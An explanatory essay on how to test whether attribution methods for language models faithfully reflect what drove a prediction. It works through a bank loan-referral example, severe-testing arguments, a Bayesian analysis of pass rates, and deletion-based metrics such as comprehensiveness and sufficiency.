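# Faithfulness tests for explanations of language models: why an attribution method must be able to fail

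## What an attribution says about a language model

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that takes text as input and returns a prediction or more text. It computes each output using millions or billions of learned numbers that come with no explanation. An explanation method is any procedure that produces an account of why a model gave a particular output. One widely used kind of account is an attribution, which assigns each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Faithfulness tests check whether such an account reflects what actually led the model to produce the output.

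*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) writes the attribution for a text as a list of numerical scores, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). Software usually displays the scores by highlighting the text, with darker shading for larger scores.

Suppose a bank asks small businesses applying for loans to describe themselves in a free-text box. A language model, bought from a vendor, reads the text and recommends "approve" or "refer", where "refer" sends the application to a human underwriter. One applicant writes: "We have run the bakery for six years. We missed two payments in March, when a flood closed the shop, and have been up to date since." The model returns "refer", and the vendor's software shades the words "missed" and "payments".

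The highlight then goes to the bank's model risk reviewer, who is independent of the developers and judges whether the model is fit for its use, not whether the baker should get the loan. Bank supervisors call this work effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts with the skill, independence and standing to bring about changes. The reviewer needs to know whether the model refers applications for reasons the bank could defend, such as missed payments, or because of something else in the text, such as the applicant's trade, a place name, or the clumsy English of someone writing in a second language. The highlight is supposed to show which words led the model to refer this application. That question is imprecise, and every attribution method replaces it with a more exact one.

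### Six ways to compute the scores

$f(x)$ is the model's score for "refer" on application $x$, and $x_i$ is the $i$-th of its $d$ words. Most methods also need a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of the words. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace this need to how people ordinarily assign blame, which is by comparing what happened with a case in which the cause was absent.

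**Leave-one-out deletion** makes the comparison directly. Remove one word, run the model again, and record the drop:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Li and colleagues applied the idea to language in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), where they erased words, phrases and parts of the model's internal representation. They measured improvements as well as harm, because a model that does better without a word was relying on the wrong thing. One of their measures, which the survey *Sequential Interpretability* (2020) sets out, divides the change in log-likelihood by the original log-likelihood and averages over a whole corpus, so it describes the model's general behavior rather than its handling of one baker. For a single application, the score means that the "refer" score would have been $\phi_i$ lower without this word and with everything else in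 place. The reference input is the same text with the word removed, and somebody has to choose what replaces it (nothing, a blank marker, a neutral word). Replacing it with nothing can leave ungrammatical text, such as "We two payments in March", and the model may be reacting to the broken grammar.

**Gradient times input** avoids rerunning the model. A language model turns each word into a vector of numbers, its embedding, and calculus gives the rate at which the output would change if those numbers moved slightly:

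$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For text, the dot is a product summed over the coordinates of the embedding. The attribution describes the effect of very small changes to the actual application, extrapolated in a straight line down to zero, so zero is the implicit baseline. The extrapolation is exact only for a linear model, and Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable case where it fails completely. Let $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the attribution is zero, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 produced the entire output. Similarly, if an application contains enough bad news to push the "refer" score to its ceiling, the attribution could show hardly any shading.

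**Integrated gradients**, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with flat stretches by collecting gradients all the way along a straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since the integral of a function's rate of change along a path is the total change. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which the three authors found accurate to within 5 per cent, and they advise developers to check that the scores add up. The attribution therefore supports the claim that $\phi_i$ is word $i$'s share of the gap between this application's score and the baseline's score. For text, they recommend a baseline in which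 every embedding is zero, although no sentence corresponds to that input. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors, so zero is the limit of unimportance. They also ask for a baseline whose score is close to zero, which a reviewer can check with one run of the model. If the vendor's model scores the baseline as a strong "refer", the highlight divides up a different quantity from the one the reader assumes.

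**Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. Let $N$ be the set of all words, and $v(S)$ the model's score when only the words in the subset $S$ are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

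The formula gives the average change in the score when word $i$ is added to the application, taken over all orders in which the words could be added one at a time. The attribution supports a claim about that average. Lundberg and Lee proved that, within a broad class of additive methods, only one solution has a certain set of desirable properties, but their proof takes $v$ as given. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that one can fill the gaps with fixed reference values or with whatever is likely given the remaining words. The two choices agree only when the features are statistically independent, which words in a sentence are not. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, likewise list the unclear choice of baseline among SHAP's limits for language models. Another limit is the amount of computation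 required. The baker's 27 words have about 134 million subsets, so any software that reports Shapley values for them has estimated those values by sampling, which adds noise.

**LIME**, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, fits a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single input. The software makes many copies of the application with random words knocked out, runs the model on each, and looks for the simple function $g$ that best reproduces the results:

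$$g^* = \arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(x_z) - g(z)\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

Here $z$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which words stayed, $x_z$ is the resulting text, $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients are the attribution. They support the claim that a sum of word scores approximates the model on damaged copies of this application, under this weighting. The coefficients alone do not show how good the approximation is, so a reviewer would want the size of the error reported with them. The reference is the full set of copies together with the weighting. Palikhe and colleagues note that the coefficients need not sum to the model's output, and that an absent word can still receive a score.

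**Attention weights** are quantities the model computes anyway. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each layer updates the representation of a word by mixing in information from other words. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, set out the calculation. The share of word $j$ in the update of word $i$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_q}}\right)$$

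where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d_q$ that the layer derives from the two words, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that sum to one. The weight licenses a claim about one step inside the model: this layer mixed this much of word $j$ into word $i$. It has no baseline because it compares nothing with anything, and for the same reason it supports no conclusion about what the model would have done without the word. Sundararajan and colleagues objected early on that attention is only one of the routes by which an input word can influence an output. Sarpong and Commey cite later work in which quite different attention patterns gave nearly identical predictions. There is a practical difficulty as well, since a model has many layers, and whoever draws an attention highlight has to pick one or combine them by some rule.

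### One model, several right answers

A model small enough to work through by hand shows how much these definitions differ. Sarpong and Commey use $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. If $x_1$ records whether "missed" is present and $x_2$ whether "payments" is, the score rises only when both appear. The function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ covers the opposite case, in which either of two passages, say the missed payments and the flood, is enough for "refer".

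| Method | Both needed | Either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out deletion | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME, all four copies weighted equally | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| LIME, nearly all weight on the original | close to 1 and 1 | close to 0 and 0 |

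The table omits attention because the function $f$ does not determine it; two models with the same outputs can have different attention weights. The LIME rows assume no complexity penalty. If each deleted word multiplies a copy's weight by $\varepsilon$, the coefficient in the first case is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, so the vendor's choice of $\varepsilon$ can move the score anywhere between a half and one.

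The right-hand column should worry a reviewer more. Deletion correctly gives both passages a score of zero, because removing either one alone leaves the recommendation unchanged. But a score of zero doesn't justify reading the blank highlight as "the flood played no part."

Changing the baseline also changes the attribution, even when the method stays the same. If the baseline for the baker's text is "We missed two deliveries in March", which contains "missed" but not "payments", integrated gradients now gives 0 to "missed" and 1 to "payments". Sarpong and Commey regard both attributions as valid, each for its own comparison. They also report a study by Krishna and colleagues, who ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Some of that disagreement must arise because the methods measure different things,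 and disagreement alone does not show that any of them is wrong. It does mean that readers can't check a highlight without knowing its method and baseline, because they can't tell exactly what it means.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation that shades the words "missed" and "payments" persuades mainly because a sensible underwriter would have picked the same words. This reaction confuses two properties that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what drove the model's output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that in such a setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

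They therefore hold that human judgement has no place in measuring faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. If the vendor's model referred bakeries whatever else the text contained, but the highlighting software still shaded "missed payments", underwriters would rate the highlight as highly as before. An explanation can also seem implausible and still be faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and the scores marked the name "charles" as a trigger for a yes-or-no answer. The highlight would look the same whether the model really relied on the name, which is the kind of thing a reviewer hopes to find, or the method was wrong.

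Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic can find a counterexample to any explanation method, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will depart from it somewhere. They would therefore rather measure degrees of faithfulness, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, than require perfection. A method might work well on two-sentence applications and badly on two-page ones.

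Sun adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps its user do the job, as a separate quality. An explanation can help people catch a model's mistakes without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlighted text had affected the model's answers.

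Experiments on real users also give this hope little support. In the first of three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by inferring a missing panel. They answered alone, then saw a model's prediction, then saw an explanation, and could revise their answer at each stage. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap made by deletion attribution, which blanked out one small window of the image at a time and recorded how much the model's score changed. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the prediction and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence, on a five-point scale, was nearly flat after the prediction (3.66, then 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. When the model was wrong, participants were right 33.67 per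 cent of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. The sample was small and the researchers made no power calculation beforehand, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

The second experiment put 100 students into five groups of 20 and gave four of the groups a model that was right on six puzzles out of ten. Error recovery, the measure that matters for oversight, is the share of wrong predictions that a participant rejected in favour of the correct answer. It was 16.2 per cent for the group with written explanations and 37.5 per cent for the group that saw the model's probabilities instead. Recovery did not differ significantly across the conditions (p = .055), and the two groups saw predictions from different models, so the result does not establish that written explanations make errors harder to spot. No form of explanation raised accuracy significantly above the level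 reached with the prediction alone.

The results were different on verbal reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Among 80 participants, those who saw a language model's explanations reached 72.5 per cent accuracy, against 48.5 per cent for those who saw only the prediction. They also recovered from 47.5 per cent of the model's errors, against 27.5 per cent. (The paper prints the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, which looks like a copying error in one of the two places.) So explanations can help people a good deal, at least on some tasks. Cohen and colleagues note that the task, model and style of explanation all changed together between the experiments, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

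In the third experiment, one group saw the model's predictions alongside human experts' explanations, taken from a commercial preparation guide and an earlier study. These explanations had no connection with the model, so they could not have been faithful to it. The group still scored 55.5 per cent, seven points above the group that saw only the predictions, although the paper reports no test of that gap. If the vendor produces a study in which underwriters decided better with the highlight switched on, the reviewer will learn something about underwriters but will still have no measurement of which words led the model to "refer".

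## Why a test that cannot fail gives no evidence

Suppose the vendor responds with a test of the highlight itself. Experienced underwriters looked at 200 highlighted applications and called the shading reasonable in 190, so the vendor reports a 95 per cent pass rate. To judge that figure, the reviewer needs to know how often the same underwriters would have approved highlights that did not reflect the model, and the vendor has not supplied that rate. The underwriters saw only the text and the shading, so they could judge whether a highlight was plausible but not whether it was faithful.

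### From falsifiable claims to severe tests

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific statement must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. "The model takes the whole application into account" is not falsifiable, because no output of the model would contradict it. A falsifiable claim would be "Without the words 'missed two payments', the 'refer' score for this application would be at least 0.2 lower", because running the model once more without those words could contradict it.

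A claim can be falsifiable even if no one has seriously tried to falsify it, so Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, places the requirement on the test. In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) writes that a conjecture has not passed a severe test if researchers did little or nothing that would have refuted it. In a later lecture, Mayo (2024) says there is evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a test that would probably have found it flawed, if it is flawed. She calls the probability that the test would have found such a flaw its severity. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she labels results that lack severity "Bad Evidence, No Test". The label fits the underwriters' approval, because nothing in their task would have exposed a highlight that shaded sensible words the model had ignored.

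A test can be severe against one error and useless against another. Newton's theory of gravity passed demanding astronomical tests for two centuries, but it would have passed most of them even if general relativity were true, because the two theories' predictions differed by less than astronomers could measure. Similarly, deleting "missed two payments" from the baker's text is a good test of whether the model ignores the phrase. But it cannot distinguish a model that reacts to missed payments from one that reacts to any mention of payments, because the score would fall in both cases. To distinguish them, the reviewer would have to change the phrase to "made all payments" and run the model again.

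Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, apply the demand to neural networks, which include language models. They complain that researchers too often assume that a method reflects the model and that the examples shown are typical. Many hypotheses in the field have no stated null outcome, a description of what the researchers would have seen had they been wrong. Leavitt and Morcos partly blame pictures, which can make people feel strongly that they understand a model even when the pictures depict it inaccurately. The workshop version of the paper, by Morcos and Leavitt, opens with Popper's warning that "if we are uncritical we shall always find what we want".

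They also show how to repair a bad hypothesis in stages. Their example concerns neurons that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves in an image. The first version is that these neurons are the foundation of what the network does. It cannot fail, because nobody has defined "foundation". A second version predicts that such neurons exist. This could fail, but finding some shows little unless one knows how many would turn up by chance and whether they matter. A third predicts that switching them off will lower the network's accuracy. The strongest predicts that accuracy on round objects will fall in proportion to how selective the curve neurons are, and specifies what result to expect if the network relies instead on patterns spread across many neurons.

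The vendor's highlight has reached only the second stage, where the software has found words to shade and they look right. A claim of the strongest kind would be that removing "missed two payments" lowers the "refer" score by more than removing other phrases of the same length, and by more in applications where the phrase has a higher attribution. It would also include a rival explanation, here that the model reacts to second-language English. If the rival is right, correcting the grammar while leaving the missed payments in place should lower the score more than removing "missed two payments" does.

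### What a pass is worth

The vendor's missing number enters a short calculation. Let $p$ be the reviewer's probability, before the test, that the explanation is faithful. Let $a$ be the share of faithful explanations that pass, which is the test's power, and $b$ the share of unfaithful ones that pass, which is its false-positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after a pass is

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,a}{p\,a + (1-p)\,b}$$

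If an explanation is equally likely to be faithful or unfaithful before the test, $p = 0.5$. When 95 per cent of both faithful and unfaithful explanations pass, the probability that a passing explanation is faithful is $0.475/(0.475+0.475) = 0.5$, the same as before the test. If only 20 per cent of the unfaithful ones pass, that probability is $0.475/(0.475+0.1)$, or about 83 per cent.

| Unfaithful explanations that pass | Probability of faithfulness after a pass | After a fail |
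|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% |

All four rows assume even prior odds and a test that 95 per cent of faithful explanations pass, so the vendor could advertise the same figure for each. In the first row, neither a pass nor a fail changes the odds. Running that test on ten thousand applications would not change them either, because each pass multiplies the odds by $a/b$, which is 1.

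Mayo would not frame it this way, because she separates how well a claim has been tested from how probable it is. Reviewers may well disagree about the prior, and a sceptic who starts at 10 per cent reaches only 35 per cent after a pass in the third row. But the multiplier, 4.75, is the same whatever the prior. Nobody can calculate it without knowing how often unfaithful explanations pass, and Mayo's approach also needs that number.

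The false-positive rate also depends on how the vendor arrived at the result. *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) points out that data dredging and cherry-picking often lead researchers to infer an effect where there is none. Attribution software gives many opportunities for this, because someone has to choose the method, the baseline and the number of samples. Suppose the vendor tries ten unfaithful versions, each with a 20 per cent chance of passing, and reports the best. If the outcomes are independent, at least one version passes with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89 per cent. Ten faithful versions would almost certainly produce a pass as well, so the reported pass raises a prior of 50 per cent only to about 53 per cent. Versions of one method tend to pass or fail together, so the real inflation is smaller, but the reviewer cannot correct for it without knowing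 how many versions the vendor tried.

### Refuted claims and empty results

Falsification capacity is the ability of a method, together with its test, to return a negative result. The result is negative if an experiment contradicts a claim that the attribution implies about the model, or if the method reports that it found nothing. A method may be able to produce only one of these kinds of negative result.

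An experiment can refute a claim only if it measures something the method has not already measured. If a vendor validates a leave-one-out score by deleting the same word again, the check will always succeed because it repeats the original calculation. Deleting two high-scoring words together, or replacing a word instead of deleting it, could fail to produce the expected drop.

The experiment must also match the claim. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients, among other methods, for giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the outcome the model predicts. Suppose a firm's recorded arrears are its true arrears plus a bookkeeping error, and the model also receives the error as a separate input. A good model subtracts the error, even though the error is unrelated to the firm's credit. Attribution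 methods will give the error a nonzero score, and they should, because the model uses it. The score is misleading about who repays loans but correct about the model, so an experiment on repayment data could not show it to be unfaithful.

An attribution method should also be able to return an empty result. A reviewer often wants to know whether the model relies on anything it shouldn't, and shading on a place name is stronger evidence of this if the method would have left the name blank for a model that ignored it. Attention weights can't be empty, because every word that a layer covers gets a positive share, whatever the model does with it. LIME fits a simple function to any set of outputs it receives. The assurance blog *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* points out that if this function disagrees with the model in places the sampling missed, the explanation is wrong and the method has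 no built-in way to detect the error.

### Shapley values share out the whole gap

Like integrated gradients, Shapley values satisfy completeness, so whenever the model scores the application and the baseline differently, at least one word must receive a nonzero score. The method therefore cannot return the result that no word in particular was responsible for the difference.

Suppose a useless model scores an application 1 if it has an odd number of words and 0 if it has an even number. The baker's text has 27 words and scores 1, while an empty text scores 0, so the Shapley values must add up to 1. Because only the number of words affects the score, each word gets 1/27, or about 0.037. If these values were computed exactly, every word would be highlighted in the same tint, and an alert reader might guess that something was wrong.

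In practice the software has to estimate the values. One common procedure adds the words one at a time in a random order, records each change in the score, and averages over many orders. In this model, each added word changes the score by $+1$ or $-1$, depending only on whether its place in the order is odd or even. After 1,000 orders the standard error of each average is about 0.032, almost as large as the true value. Some words will get estimates near 0.10 and others below zero, and the software will shade the text to match. The estimates still add up to exactly 1, because the changes within each order do, so checking the total does not reveal the error. A second run with new random orders would reveal it, because different words would get the highest values. Adding that rerun allows the method to return a negative result, which it could not do on its own.

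Shapley values have one protection against false credit. In the interventional version, which fills gaps without regard to the remaining words, adding a word that the model does not use never changes the score, so the word's exact value is zero. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* restates the general form of this rule, which Sundararajan and colleagues had proposed as an axiom. The guarantee covers only exact values, and an estimate fitted to a sample of subsets can be nonzero. The guarantee also fails when the software fills the gaps with whatever is likely given the remaining words. Suppose the model reads only the word "payments". Since "payments" often follows "missed", the software is more likely to fill in "payments" when "missed" is present, so "missed" gets credit even though the model does not use it.

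The guarantee does not run in the other direction, because a word the model uses can also get zero. Let the "refer" score be 0 when an application mentions neither a flood nor missed payments, 0.4 when it mentions only the flood, 0.8 when it mentions only the missed payments, and 0.4 when it mentions both, because the flood partly excuses the arrears. The Shapley value of the flood is

$$\phi_{\text{flood}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 - 0.8) = 0$$

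The missed payments get 0.4, which is the whole gap. The software leaves the flood unshaded, although deleting it would double the baker's score. The flood raises the score in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so its average effect is zero.

### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

Completeness causes further trouble when the reader wants to know how the model behaves close to a given application. Take two models of a single number $x$, with a baseline of 0:

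$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x = 1$. Because $x$ is the only input, integrated gradients and Shapley values must attribute the whole difference to it, giving it an attribution of 1 in both models. But the slope of $f$ there is 1, while the slope of $g$ is $3 - 4x = -1$. Raising $x$ to 1.1 increases $f$ to 1.1 and reduces $g$ to 0.88. If $x$ were the size of the loan, in some suitable unit, a business that asked for slightly more would be more likely to face referral under $f$ and less likely under $g$, but the two highlights would be identical.

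Both attributions are correct, since moving $x$ from 0 to 1 did raise both outputs by 1. The mistake is to read the score as a prediction of what a further small change in $x$ would do. The plain gradient predicts that correctly here, with $+1$ and $-1$, but it can also be zero for an input that produced the entire output.

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem is general. The result applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if its attribution for a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. For moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, using such attributions to infer a model's behaviour can be no better than random guessing. These inferences include whether raising an input raises the output, whether the model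 relies on a spurious feature, and what an applicant could change to get a different decision.

The same problem arises with several inputs, as in models that add together a separate curve for each input. With a fixed baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input the change in its own curve from the baseline value to the actual value. Bending a curve up or down near the actual value changes no attribution, as long as the curve's height at those two points stays the same. Two models that differ only in such a bend therefore get the same attributions, and any rule that uses the attributions to decide whether a model is rising or falling must give the same answer for both. If each rising model is paired with a falling one in this way, the rule reports "rising" equally often for both groups, so $a = b$ in the calculation above.

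These conditions limit what a reviewer can conclude. The theorems describe what can happen within a rich class of models, and the vendor's model may behave better than the worst model in that class. The theorems also assume continuous inputs, which can change by small amounts. A word is either present or absent, although its embedding is a list of continuous numbers. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images, not text.

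A similar problem arises for words, even when the method uses no calculus. Shapley values with a blank baseline compare texts that contain "two" with texts where that slot is blank. The software never runs the model on "We missed one payment in March", so the attribution for "two" would be the same whether that sentence scored far lower or slightly higher than the one with "two". The obvious remedy is to run the model on that sentence. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend essentially this, noting that once the user has defined the task concretely, repeated evaluations of the model can outperform many attribution methods that are more elaborate.

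### Objections

A claim that a method is faithful to some degree can fail a test, just as a universal claim can. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that faithfulness is a matter of degree. If they are right, sorting explanations into faithful and unfaithful ones is artificial, and a rule that rejects a method after one refutation would reject every method. That is a good argument against universal claims. A vendor might instead predict that, on applications of under 100 words, deleting the top-scored phrase will lower the "refer" score by more than deleting a random phrase of the same length in at least 80 per cent of cases. This prediction allows for exceptions, but a result of 55 per cent would still refute it. Someone has to choose the 80 per cent threshold before the results come in. The reviewer can then use the same calculation as before, but compare how often good and poor explanations would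 reach the observed score instead of comparing pass rates.

Another objection is that explanations can be useful without being evidence in an audit. In *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used an explanation method. Eighteen named debugging among their goals, and 26 said that the method had helped moderately or significantly. The survey was small, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more inclined to answer. Still, the objection seems sound for debugging. A developer who sees "bakery" shaded can rewrite twenty applications with a different trade and find out within minutes whether the model treats them differently. The highlight suggests what to test, and the evidence comes from the rewritten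 applications. Leavitt and Morcos explicitly accept using a method to suggest a hypothesis that other methods then test. A poor hint wastes some of the developer's time, but if the reviewer approves the model because of the highlight, nobody tests whether the hint was right.

The most important objection in practice is that a failed test may reflect a fault in the test rather than in the explanation. The prediction that the score will drop when the software deletes "missed" assumes that the attribution is right and that the model handles "We two payments in March" as it handles ordinary English. If the score does not drop, either assumption could be wrong. Mayo defines a severe test as one that finds a flaw "just if" there is one, so it should also pass sound claims. Suppose that broken grammar causes 40 per cent of faithful explanations to fail, while 20 per cent of unfaithful ones still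 pass. A fail is then still evidence against faithfulness but falls well short of refuting it, because with even prior odds it lowers the probability of faithfulness to 33 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for the better test in the table.

Sometimes people dispute whether the test measures a fault at all. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with identical outputs receive identical attributions. Many methods fail this requirement, which Leavitt and Morcos take as a sign that those methods do not reflect meaningful properties of the model. In the workshop version, however, Morcos and Leavitt say that whether the attributions should match depends on the question, because a researcher who cares about a network's intermediate layers would want them to differ. An attention highlight could fail this test and still be a good description of one layer. But a vendor can use this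 defence after any failure, and if the vendor always blames the test, nothing can refute the vendor's claim. This is a reason to settle what the test measures, and how often it rejects good explanations, before running it.

### Definitions before methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues trace such disputes to researchers building methods before defining what an explanation is and which properties it should have. Their position paper gives faithfulness as an example. Some tests randomise the model's weights, others perturb the input, and others retrain the model without the supposedly important features. Each tests a different requirement, so a method can pass one and fail another, and researchers then disagree about whether it is faithful.

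They measured the imbalance by having a language model answer fixed yes-or-no questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences. The model classed 77 per cent of the papers as proposing a new method, 11 per cent as formally defining the explanation's goal, and 56 per cent as claiming to evaluate faithfulness. These figures cover what the papers claim, not how well they did it. The authors checked only 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22, but a similar error rate across all the papers would not explain the gap between 77 and 11 per cent.

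Of the 34 survey respondents, fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The check respondents named most often, also with fifteen mentions, was comparison with expert knowledge, which is what the vendor's underwriters did with their 200 applications.

Moshkovitz and colleagues ask that papers define the explanation's objective precisely and make a main claim that an experiment could refute. They want work on new methods to continue, but no longer to take priority. They also consider the objection that machine learning has usually advanced by finding working methods first and developing theory later. They answer that deep learning researchers could use predictive accuracy to tell which ideas were working, while explainability researchers have no comparable signal.

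## Tests that remove or keep the cited words

If the words "missed two payments" led the model to refer the baker, deleting them should lower the "refer" score, and keeping only those words should leave it high. Either prediction could turn out false, so researchers have built their standard faithfulness tests around them. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gave these tests the names and formulas still in wide use. It is a benchmark of seven collections of texts, including film reviews and factual claims to check against sources, in which people marked the passages that support the right answer. An explanation's agreement with those marks measures its plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues edit the text and run the model again.

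### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let $r$ be the cited words and $x \setminus r$ the application without them. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's score when the software deletes the cited words, and sufficiency is the drop when it deletes everything else:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, because a low sufficiency value means that the cited words alone nearly reproduce the original score. Suppose the model gives the baker a 0.90 probability of "refer". If deleting the three top-scored words, "missed two payments", lowers the probability to 0.55, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If those three words alone score 0.80, sufficiency is 0.10.

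Both formulas need a list of cited words, but most methods give every word a score, so someone has to decide where the list ends. DeYoung and colleagues also average over several lengths:

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\big]$$

Here $r_0$ is empty and the other sets hold the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. For the baker's 27 words, these deletions range from less than one word to half the text, so the average depends heavily on the chosen sizes. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), a study of models with pruned attention layers, uses 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 per cent instead. That choice would usually give the same highlight a higher score, because those deletions remove more text on average. A reviewer can't compare two vendors' figures without knowing which sizes each used.

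### What random words would have done

The drop of 0.35 from deleting the three cited words should be compared with the drop from deleting three words at random. If random deletion lowers the score to 0.60 on average, a drop of 0.30, then only the remaining 0.05 can be credited to the attribution's choice of words.

The vendor's test will rarely fail a highlight if it passes every drop above 0.20. If the drops from random triples follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, about 84 per cent of random triples would pass. Suppose faithful highlights pass 95 per cent of the time and unfaithful ones do no better than random words. A pass then raises the probability that a highlight is faithful from 50 per cent to only 53 per cent. On the same curve, 31 per cent of random triples would match or beat the cited words' drop of 0.35. A reviewer with access to the model would not need to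 assume a bell curve, because the baker's text contains only 2,925 sets of three words, and the reviewer could run a few hundred of them and count how many do as well as the cited words.

The test must delete as many random words as cited words, since deleting ten random words would normally do more damage than deleting three. DeYoung and colleagues make this comparison by scoring words at random and averaging over ten runs. The table shows comprehensiveness, averaged over their five deletion sizes, for models built on BERT, an earlier language model.

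| Task | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Checking claims | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

LIME clearly beat random words on all four tasks. Attention beat them by only 0.003 on checking claims. On the last task, attention produced a drop of 0.105, larger than any it produced on the middle two, but random words produced a drop of 0.081. In the sufficiency test on that task, the words that attention ranked highest preserved the prediction less well than random words did (a loss of 0.583 against 0.487).

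Random words are a weak baseline. Many of them will be "the" or "for", so software that shaded nouns and verbs without consulting the model could beat them. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) added a harder control for images by ranking pixels with an edge detector, which uses only the picture and not the model. The equivalent for the baker would be the words an underwriter shades before seeing any output. If the vendor's highlight beats that list, it reflects something about this particular model. A tie is harder to interpret, because even a faithful highlight would tie if the model relies on the same words the underwriter would choose.

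### Words that back each other up

Deletion scores can also mislead when the words in a text depend on one another. Suppose the model's referral score is 0.90 when a text mentions the missed payments, the flood or both, and 0.20 when it mentions neither. If a text mentions both, a highlight that cites only the missed payments gets a comprehensiveness of zero, because the flood keeps the score at 0.90 after they are deleted. This looks like complete failure, although the model does use the missed payments. Sufficiency is also zero, which is a perfect result, because the missed payments alone give the same score as the full text.

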